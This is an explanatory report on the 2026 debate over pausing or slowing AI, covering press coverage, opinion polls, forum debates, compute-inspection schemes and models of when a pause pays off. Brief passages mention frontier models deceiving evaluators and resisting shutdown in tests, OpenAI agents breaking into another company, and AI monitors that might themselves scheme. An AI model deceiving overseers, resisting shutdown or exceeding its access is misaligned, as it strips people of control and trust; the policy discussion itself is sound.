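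*The Thinking Game*, a film made with Google DeepMind's cooperation, has probably reached far more people. It follows Hassabis and the company's work on the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis had invited the director in. Cohen (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* that the film was nearing 300 million views on YouTube by January 2026. Coxon's first post had 172 million. Views on different sites don't measure the same thing, and many people may have stopped watching early. Still, the film's popularity counts against the view that frightening stories always win online. There is demand for frightening films too. Weitzman (2026), reviewing Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* at the Tribeca festival in June, found it both enlightening and likely to cause anxiety.

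### Famous names and yes-or-no questions

Critics also complain that journalists give celebrities too much weight. Headlines about the 2023 letter support this complaint. Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign" and The Asia Business Daily mentioned Elon Musk's participation, though more than a thousand other people had signed it.

The content studies measure how much reporters rely on the AI industry. In British coverage from 2018, 33% of sources came from industry, and nearly 60% of articles were about its products, initiatives or announcements, according to Nieman Lab. Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* found that technology companies and the government strongly influenced French coverage between 2012 and 2022. Relying on industry affects the tone, since the American dailies in *Disappointment or hype?* were more positive when only developers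 or sellers discussed their own tools. In September 2026, however, reporters who relied on company heads would have ended up with more warnings, because the company heads were giving them.

The complaint that journalists treat a pause as a yes-or-no question is harder to test, because nobody has counted how often they do so. A clear example comes from the week of Amodei's essay. Amodei had proposed pacing development rather than pausing it, and The Straits Times called the plan a "speed limit". But when BNN Bloomberg published Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), its summary said that the heads of leading AI labs had "come together to call for a pause", or nearly that, and the page's title asked why tech companies were "pausing new developments". Someone who agreed with Amodei would have had to reject the pause in that summary while supporting the plan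 it was describing.

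## What do surveys show the public and AI experts want?

In September 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but they wanted to slow it rather than stop it. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Dario Amodei's first essay. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

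Democrats were more worried about the pace of AI development (76%) than Republicans (54%). The margin of error is wider for one party than for the whole sample, so the true figure could be about half of Republicans. Even half is a lot, given that President Trump had called the idea of pacing AI a conspiracy ten days before the interviews began.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" may want anything from safety tests to a shutdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, came closer to asking about remedies. It found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's. But "slow" could mean a delay of two weeks or ten years. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though some were also optimistic about scientific advances.

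### Did September change people's minds?

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, more than six months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Compared with the 64% in late September, the 63% makes it look as if the biggest AI news story in years had no effect.

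The two polls are hard to compare because another 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for an unsure group. If we exclude the unsure from Pew's results, 75% of the rest thought AI was moving too quickly, and that share appears to have fallen 11 points by September. If most of the unsure would have chosen "about right" when pressed, there was hardly any change. We can't tell from these two polls which is correct. To find out, someone would have to ask similar samples the same question, with the same answer options, before and after the resignation.

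In a May poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, reports that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was developing too fast, since a person who is delighted by AI can also be surprised by its speed.

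Pew has also asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, which gives a better record of change over time. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares the results. In 2021, about two people were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, with 52% mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first, but this small difference in wording seems unlikely to explain such a large shift. So Americans had become much gloomier about AI before September.

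### Earlier polls on pausing and slowing

Polls on pausing AI development go back to the 2023 open letter. About 60% of people supported the letter's proposed six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, the same month as its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a poll in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.

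Other pollsters asked people to choose between care and speed. In the Axios Harris poll covered by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News finding that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Question in brief | Answers | Reported by |
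|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Six-month pause | About 60% in favour | Roussel and colleagues |
| 2025 | Axios and Harris | How businesses should develop AI | Get it right, even if slower: 77%. Advance rapidly: 23% | The Daily Beast |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue | Immediate pause until proof of safety | Just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute |
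| December 2025 | Fox News | Careful or rapid development | Careful, to manage risks: 8 in 10. Rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China: 2 in 10 | Balara |
| February 2026 | Pew | Pace of AI | Too quick: 63%. About right: 19%. Too slow: 2%. Not sure: 16% | Pew Research Center |
| May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | Pace of AI | Too fast: 71% | Tech Newsday |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Slowing or stopping AI | Slow it, but don't stop it | CBS News |
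| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Pace of AI in the US | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% | Fortune |

### The same opinions can give 64% or 15%

The table's apparent shift from public support for a pause to support for a slowdown could be due entirely to changes in the survey questions.

Support for a pause can depend on the answers a poll offers. If 15 out of 100 people want AI development to stop, 55 want it to go slower and 30 want it to continue as it is, a poll offering those three options will find that 15% want to stop. Suppose another poll asks the same people whether they would support a pause until AI is proven safe, yes or no. The 15 will say yes, and most of the 55 probably will too, because a pause is closer to what they want than continuing as now. If 49 of the 55 say yes, support for a pause is 64%.

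Real survey questions about a pause differ in what they measure. A yes-or-no question counts everyone who would accept a pause, while a question with several options counts only those who like a pause best. In a made-up example, 64% support a halt on the yes-or-no question and 15% choose it from several options. A newspaper that printed the first result one year and the second the next could report that support had collapsed, or that it had surged if it printed them in the other order.

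In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so if everyone answered both questions, more than a third supported both.

The two kinds of question help with different decisions. The first would be more useful to a senator voting yes or no on a moratorium, and the second to a government choosing between Amodei's pacing and PauseAI's treaty.

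### Who asked, and whom

The Future of Life Institute wanted a high number, which is a reason to look closely at its question, though it doesn't make the result false. Few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when they haven't heard how long the wait might last or what might be lost by waiting.

Roussel and colleagues cite a 64% result from the institute and write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. Two of the seven people who wrote the paper, including Anthony Aguirre, work with the institute. The paper describes the result as the share of Americans who think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, while the institute's summary refers to a pause on development. If both descriptions refer to the same answers, the difference matters, because companies could keep training most models if only superintelligence were barred, but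 perhaps not under a pause on development.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. AP-NORC, Pew and Quinnipiac choose people at random. Many cheaper polls use online panels that anyone can join, and Roser excludes all of them. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. People also sign up for YouGov's panel, although the company adjusts its results to match the population. Sign-up recruitment might partly explain why YouGov's 71% is the highest of the three figures on pace.

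### Are people afraid of extinction?

In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In all, 73% were concerned (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33% thought there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction.

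Public opinion may well have been the same in both polls, even if campaigners quote the 73% and sceptics the 33%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, because 2% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, but would not call it a high risk. The share who were *very* concerned, 38%, is much closer to the second poll's 33%.

In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause humanity's extinction. Concern probably rose in the three years between that poll and the 73% result. But the rise may be smaller than 30 points, because the 73% figure is for a threat to survival that "could potentially" happen, which is a weaker idea than extinction.

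Extinction was the least common of the fears ABC News reported. Many more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Such worries are reasons to want slower AI development, though not necessarily a halt to training.

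About two-thirds of people in the ABC News poll opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed them in their own communities. About a third saw a high risk of extinction, so at least half of the opponents must have had some other reason. Campaigners therefore can't assume that all of them support a pause on AI.

### How firm are these views?

In May 2026, 40% of registered voters thought it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it was very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). But these figures don't measure whether the issue would decide anyone's vote, since the same person might also call rent, healthcare and immigration urgent, and vote on one of those instead.

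Support for a pause would matter most to politicians if it moved votes between parties, but there was little sign that it would. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% trusted the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it. A voter who trusts neither party on AI has no reason to switch parties over the issue.

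This weakens one way Roussel and colleagues use the polls. They model two rival states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing is the better choice for a state once the harm it expects from losing control is large enough compared with what it would gain by winning. They argue that this perceived harm is rising, and cite public opinion as part of the evidence. But the model depends on how much harm the state expects, and in September the American government and public were clearly not equally afraid.

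Many people polled about AI may know little about it. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at Pew, told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that only 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. When Pew asked people to describe the risks of AI in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks AI may be unusual because films prepared people to fear it, whereas she could not remember a film about a sinister smartphone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, also mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about its poll, but his main worry was self-driving trucks running up and down the I-35 motorway all day and night.

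Public opinion on AI does not seem to come mostly from films and headlines. If it did, it should be easy to change, but the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier suggest that it shifts only a little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also reports that half of all adults were worried about AI, and that this worry was not limited to people who avoid it.

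The public also favors caution when a poll question briefly mentions competition with China. In the Fox News poll, only 2 in 10 voters chose rapid development, even when it was presented as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, a view more common among Republicans than Democrats.

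Neither result settles the matter. People can rate both control and competition as very important, and no pollster made them choose. The careful option in the Fox News poll also included a benefit, managing risks to the United States, but no warning that a careful country might lose. A harder question would be whether America should pause for two years even if China didn't, presented with the best arguments on each side. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of voters by a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, lists some good ones. Opponents say early rules would forfeit gains for small businesses and cede strategic ground to China. Supporters answer that frontier models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests.

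What people would personally lose if AI slowed down probably matters more to them than the polls on pace suggest. Rutgers found in August that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is a clear majority, but well below the 77% who chose caution in the Axios Harris poll, which offered only two options and described the cautious one as getting AI right. In the ABC News poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, and many of that 50% might object to a pause if it took away something they use.

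People are also unsure who should decide how advanced AI develops. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll most favoured international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. International scientific organisations have no power to stop anyone, and national regulators answer to politicians whom many voters don't trust on AI.

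### Do experts want the same thing?

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, though this doesn't mean they want faster development. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 AI experts in 2024. According to Wiblin's summary, 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Among the experts, 51% would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* also found that the two groups differed widely on whether AI was likely to increase productivity or think on its own.

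These questions are about what AI will do, and the answers don't show what someone thinks of a pause. Amodei is very hopeful about AI and still wants to slow down. A pessimist might oppose a pause if she thought less careful developers would use the time to catch up.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which gave the odds of extinction quoted earlier, also asked about the pace of progress. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and no majority favored slowing down. They answered three years ago, with far weaker models in mind than those of 2026.

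In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used the same wording to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about a ban, though only on AI systems that could feel things such as pleasure and pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| View of AI that can feel | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
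| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |

The public was more cautious than the researchers on every line of the table. More surprisingly, the first two lines show that more of the public agreed than disagreed that developers should choose not to build such AI, but, by a similar margin, more disagreed than agreed that governments should ban it. Each person saw a random half of the statements, so about 410 people judged each one. With that many responses, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

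If people feel the same way about frontier models, more of them will tell pollsters that companies should pause than that the government should make companies pause. This is a guess, because people might oppose building sentient AI out of concern for the AI itself, and that concern is no reason to fear a more powerful chatbot.

### Evidence from outside the United States

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Most of them lived in Europe. Among the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 77% expected it to have one in future, compared with 46% and 51% of the practitioners. The questions covered AI's benefits and risks, as well as art, consciousness and the use of copyrighted work, so the survey is about optimism towards AI rather than how fast it should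 be developed.

About half of the surveyed people who build or study AI expected it to do more harm than good. But the researchers collected the responses in 2025 from people they found through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people trade survey answers. In the public group, 30% worked in technology. Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap between the two groups is large enough to take seriously, and it is in the same direction as the gap Pew found. However, the exact percentages could easily be wrong, and they can't represent European opinion.

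Loakman and Lin also describe two older surveys from other countries. In Germany, 122 participants in a 2023 study were most worried about cybersecurity and thought AI was unlikely to threaten their careers. Hacking was also the top concern among Americans in the 2026 ABC News poll, but 65% of them saw a high risk to many jobs. Germans may have been less worried about work, or the difference may be due to three years of improvement in AI models. In Australia, a 2020 survey found that most people understood AI well enough to discuss it, even when they said they didn't know much about it.

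## How does specialist discussion of long pauses differ from the popular debate?

The researchers, forecasters and bloggers who write about AI risk mainly for one another spend more time than the popular debate does on when a pause should start, how long it should last and how it should end. Much of the popular debate is about whether to accept a pause whose terms are already set. Poll questions, for example, often specify a pause of six months, or one that lasts until somebody proves that AI is safe. Respondents can say yes or no, but they can't say they would prefer a two-year pause that starts later.

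Specialist discussion is more detailed than the popular debate, as two texts from 2026 show. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign page fronted by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, asks visitors to sign a 24-word statement. The statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but doesn't say how long the slowdown should last or how it should end. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay that takes 82 minutes to read aloud, names three things that safe development needs: progress in safety, ways to measure risk, and the ability to hold AI back when necessary. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

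There are exceptions on both sides. Constantin reported that Dan Hendrycks and Max Hodak argued in front of a business audience about how to enforce a training ban. In a general-interest magazine, Landemore discussed who should set the pace of AI. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement has an exit condition. Some specialists still argue about whether to pause at all.

Specialist and popular discussions differ mostly in emphasis, as Geoffrey Irving's writing shows. In October 2026, he told TIME's readers why people should pause AI. A month later, he explained on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, what a company should do with its staff during a pause and when it should resume training.

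### The forum debate of September 2023

As the six months requested in the first open letter ran out, Ben West organised a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Eleven people agreed to take part, two of them anonymously. Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, found that they all thought AI was dangerous but couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. He sorted their opinions into five groups:

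- *A simple pause* of six months or so. Nobody defended this, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for it.
- *A surgical pause*, which starts just before AI becomes dangerous and ends just before less careful rivals catch up.
- *A regulatory pause*, which lasts until governments have an agency that can check new models.
- *A total stop*, for people who expect advanced AI to fool any regulator or to be too dangerous even to test.
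- *No pause*, because it would do more harm than good.

David Manheim proposed a regulatory version of the pause, in which an agency like the FDA would approve small models quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Alexander pointed out that regulators tend to err by blocking good things along with bad ones. That tradeoff makes sense if AI might kill everybody, but not if the worst it can do is produce spam.

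Nora Belrose opposed a pause because she thought alignment was going fairly well and researchers learned much more from real models than they had from years of theory. She also expected that under a pause, companies would secretly rent computers in countries that hadn't paused, the least careful researchers would join companies based there, perhaps remotely, and safety researchers would need official permission for their experiments.

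Matthew Barnett thought a pause might last far longer than its supporters wanted. Quintin Pope feared that rules would concentrate power in a few supposedly safe companies. Holly Elmore wanted campaigners to take the case for a pause to the public, who already disliked AI. She was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office.

Manheim wrote afterwards that Belrose had convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and those who expected it to go badly mostly wanted one. The study of podcast guests described earlier found a similar pattern.

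If Manheim is right, events should change people's minds. One such event came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which counts against the view that alignment was going well. But researchers also learned things about AI agents from the incident that they had not learned from any theory, which supports Belrose's point about learning from real models.

### Unused chips and better methods

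Belrose's side also argued that a pause would create a compute overhang, a buildup of computing power that developers could use all at once when the pause ended. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, developers go from 1 unit of compute to 4 and then 16, and can correct new faults at each step. If governments stop large training runs for two years but factories keep making chips, companies can go straight from 1 to 16 when the pause ends, without seeing the faults that would have appeared at 4.

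Better methods make the jump bigger. If developers also need only a third as much computing power each year for the same result, two years of progress makes the jump nine times larger, or 144-fold. The real figures are uncertain, but a sudden jump is more dangerous than several small ones if safety researchers depend on trial and error.

This argument assumes that companies keep buying chips they aren't allowed to use for larger models. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues instead that investors drive AI progress and that a pause would frighten them away, causing an "AI winter" in which only the slow improvement of chips continued. That would leave few spare chips and little overhang. Critics may fear either a sudden jump or a long winter after a pause, but a sudden jump becomes less likely as a long winter becomes more likely.

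Governments could also raise the limit on training runs in steps. If they let the largest run double in size every six months, it could grow 16-fold in two years. This approach works only if governments are still in control when the pause ends. If the pause collapses because a country withdraws, nobody would enforce the steps.

Progress in methods also limits how long any pause can last. The earlier example, in which the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls to a third each year, uses the slowest estimate cited in Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). The fastest is a sixtyfold fall each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, one chip would be enough after ten or eleven years at the slow rate, but less than three at the fast one. Both estimates come from a period when researchers could test ideas on ever larger clusters. Researchers would probably make slower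 progress during a pause, though nobody knows how much slower.

### What inspectors can check, and for how long

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. (He is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) His paper asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI in a few years' time will still be able to. It has no equations. He describes one system of control and then looks for everything that could break it. The system works roughly like this:

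1. Governments ban training runs above a certain size.
2. They find the AI chips that already exist and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres.
3. They track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few factories make them.
4. Devices on the chips, or inspectors, check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Companies can still run existing models.
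5. Governments restrict research that would make the size limit useless.
6. Rival countries check one another.

Each step can fail. Smugglers leave no records, and armies may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Developers might learn to spread one large training run over many small clusters. If countries stopped trusting the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips while inspectors watched, which would also stop them from using existing models. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

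Inspection becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the best openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left.

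Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. These are better training methods, entirely new kinds of AI, the training of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of models that can survive without people. His definition of "dangerous" includes a model that couldn't hurt anyone itself but could help to build one that would.

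He concludes that governments should prepare now, even if they don't want to pause yet. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip-making in few hands, pay for monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. He thinks these steps would be a small burden compared with losing the option to pause.

Barnett's argument is weakest on timing. He admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. But the same advice would have applied in 2023 and will apply in 2030, so it doesn't help a government judge how urgent the matter is this year. He describes trends but gives no probabilities or cost estimates. Some of his measures also have more serious drawbacks than he acknowledges. For example, he would like small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips,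 which is close to the concentration of power that Pope feared.

### Pausing too early

People who favour a surgical pause share Dwarkesh Patel's worry about stopping too early, and want to save the time for the last months before superintelligence, when the models most worth studying will exist. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, builds on this idea. He divides the options into two:

- *Plan A* is a worldwide pause, "hopefully lasting decades".
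- *Plan C* is for a world that fails to get one. The companies that take alignment seriously stop just before superintelligence, use up their lead over less careful rivals on alignment research, and release their system at the last safe moment.

Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it may well fail. He therefore objects to what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which asks careful companies to stop immediately and their employees to quit, whatever others do. If they did and the race continued, nobody careful would be left in the lead to carry out Plan C.

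Decker (2026), an economist, adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Decker compares a pause now to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early model that turned out to be harmless. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the opinions are independent. The comparison shows that people have worried too early before, but GPT-2 never broke into another company, and its harmlessness doesn't show that today's worries are premature.

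How long alignment takes matters more. A company two months ahead of its rivals can gain at most two months by stopping at the brink. That might be enough if researchers only need to fix a few known faults in a nearly finished system. But if making the risk very small takes many years, as Lifland thinks, no company's lead is long enough. Peter Barnett's point about deletion also counts against waiting until the brink, because a pause there leaves behind a model that may already be dangerous and whose deletion nobody can prove.

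Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that Plan C could account for a large share of the futures that go well, and considers this Alexander's best argument. But he doubts the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. He thinks resignations and public warnings can help with both.

### How a pause ends

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied to Alexander by changing the condition for ending the pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its training runs and perhaps also smaller research that would make models more capable. It defines the pause itself, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites others to join. If its pause does not lead others to stop, it resumes, so it risks only part of its lead.

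Irving concedes that this is harder than it sounds. A company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom act on such evidence. For example, if a rival said it was thinking about joining, the company would have to decide how long to believe it.

| Plan | Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim, 2023 | Countries that join | A regulator is ready | The regulator may approve almost nothing |
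| Alexander's Plan C | Companies that take alignment seriously | A less careful rival is about to overtake them | Nobody knows the exact size of the lead |
| Irving | One company at first | Others do not follow | The evidence is ambiguous |
| Lifland | The United States | A deal replaces it, or talks with China fail | Either side can stall |
| Alexander's Plan A | The whole world | Researchers solve alignment, or people decide never to restart | Somebody has to judge that alignment is solved |

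Decker thinks nobody can make the judgement in the last row. Even if researchers solved alignment, they would only observe that AI hadn't killed anyone yet. They would need other AI systems to examine a large model, and those might be scheming too. Decker concludes that calls for a pause are really calls for a stop.

This is true if the exit condition is certainty. But Decker then compares alignment with language. Nobody can prove that two speakers mean the same thing by a word, and people communicate anyway. A pause could likewise end when the evidence was good enough, as the testing of a new medicine does. The hard part is agreeing beforehand on how much evidence is enough. The plans that end a pause when something happens outside the laboratory, such as a rival's refusal, avoid this problem, but they can also end it before anyone has made AI safer.

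### Would anyone start again?

In November 2026, Katja Grace listed her disagreements with the people around her. She thought too little regulation was far more dangerous than too much, and she made two claims about long pauses.

One argument is that people who stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, because they won't forget about it if it is as useful as its supporters believe. One proponent of this argument compared her opponents to a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. They seemed to her to trust themselves much more than they trust future people. She found their view so strange that she wondered whether she was missing something.

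Several writers have supplied what she might be missing, though none of them was answering her post directly:

- *Momentum.* For wolajacy, a pause means an AI winter. Money and enthusiasm would be hard to bring back, and the present may be the best chance humanity will ever have.
- *Precedent.* Matthew Barnett pointed out in 2023 that some temporary bans became permanent, including the one on nuclear tests above ground, and that regulation almost ended the building of nuclear power stations in America for decades. Alexander added that nobody a century ago would have believed that California could come close to banning new houses.
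- *Intention.* Some people want the pause to last. Alexander's Plan A includes steps to "fortify" it so that it can continue indefinitely.

The last of these seems the strongest, because Grace's argument assumes that future people will want to restart. If a pause created agencies, treaties and careers that depended on it, some of those people would have reasons not to. Still, cheaper chips and better methods would make a pause harder to maintain. Most participants in 2023 thought a pause would have to be temporary, because eventually somebody could train a dangerous model on a laptop. Matthew Barnett combined the two worries, expecting a long pause either to collapse suddenly or to need harsher and harsher enforcement.

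Grace may also be right that a halt would not be permanent, but that won't comfort her critics if it lasts for decades. At least a quarter of the people alive at the start of a 40-year halt would die before it ended.

She also claims that involving the public is not very dangerous. She wrote that some of her colleagues treat the public like a wild god whom nobody should wake. Belrose gave a reason for their caution in 2023, when she predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture war largely unrelated to the state of safety research. Decker argues similarly that many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to safety, so companies won't believe that those people would ever allow a restart.

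The polls described earlier support Grace up to a point. Most Americans take the rather moderate position that AI should go slower, not stop. But Belrose was worried about the end of a pause, and no poll can yet show how people would behave then.

Grace's view of regulation also faces an older objection. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells very short stories in which heavy regulation makes extinction more likely. If that can happen, bad rules could do more harm than slowing AI down unnecessarily. For example, they could delay safety researchers more than everyone else.

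### Could a moratorium be in a country's own interest?

A long pause is no use if each country does better by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues work out when this happens, using their model of two rival states that each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C if there is a catastrophe. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys. A state that pauses never causes one, but is slower.

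If the other state is pausing, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays safe (0.85), L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B is the speed gained by racing. B equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A similar formula covers a state whose rival is racing. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

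| Situation | Both can settle on a pause if C is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the stag hunt described earlier, where each will pause if it trusts the other. Above 8.9, they pause even without trust.

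The result changes if one state is far ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten, it should pause once C reaches about 1, even against a rival that races. The state behind keeps racing until C is about 3.7, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. A government that believed the 15% risk estimate and considered extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would stop on its own. No government has stopped, so governments probably assume different numbers from the model's. The 1.6 depends heavily on the 15% estimate, and would rise to about 38 if a government thought racing carried a 1% risk for the same gain in speed. The model can't represent such a government because it ties the speed a state gains to the safety it gives up.

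The word "moratorium" is also misleading here, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, safely. The model therefore describes careful development, or a pause that ends in success, and has little bearing on a 50-year halt during which nobody wins. The researchers acknowledge that the game has only one round and two players, and that it leaves out the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which is roughly what Dario Amodei proposes.

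### What a year's delay costs

About 0.75% of people, or some 61 million, die each year. If safe superintelligence would end all deaths, a one-year pause would therefore mean many deaths that it could have prevented. If only people now alive count, the pause is worthwhile only if it makes AI enough safer to outweigh those deaths.

1. Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone if there is no pause. A person alive today then survives with probability 1 − p.
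2. With a one-year pause, the person first has to survive the year, with probability 0.9925. If the pause cuts the risk by d, the chance of surviving AI is then 1 − p + d.
3. The pause breaks even when 0.9925 × (1 − p + d) = 1 − p.
4. Solving this gives d of about 0.75 × (1 − p) percentage points.

At p = 10%, d is about 0.68 percentage points, so the pause has to reduce the risk from 10% to about 9.32%. The formula includes the factor (1 − p) because the people who die during the pause would have benefited from AI only if it had gone well.

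Longer pauses have to achieve much more.

| Risk without a pause | Needed cut, 1 year | Needed cut, 10 years | Needed cut, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.74 points | 7.7 points (impossible) | 45 points (impossible) |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7.0 points | 41 points (impossible) |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 3.9 points | 23 points |

"Impossible" means that the pause would have to remove more risk than there is. That happens after 14 years at p = 10% and after about 92 years at p = 50%. Someone who cares only about people now alive, puts the risk at 10% and believes AI would end death can support a pause of a year or two, but should oppose one of 20 years even if it made AI perfectly safe. The real limits are shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

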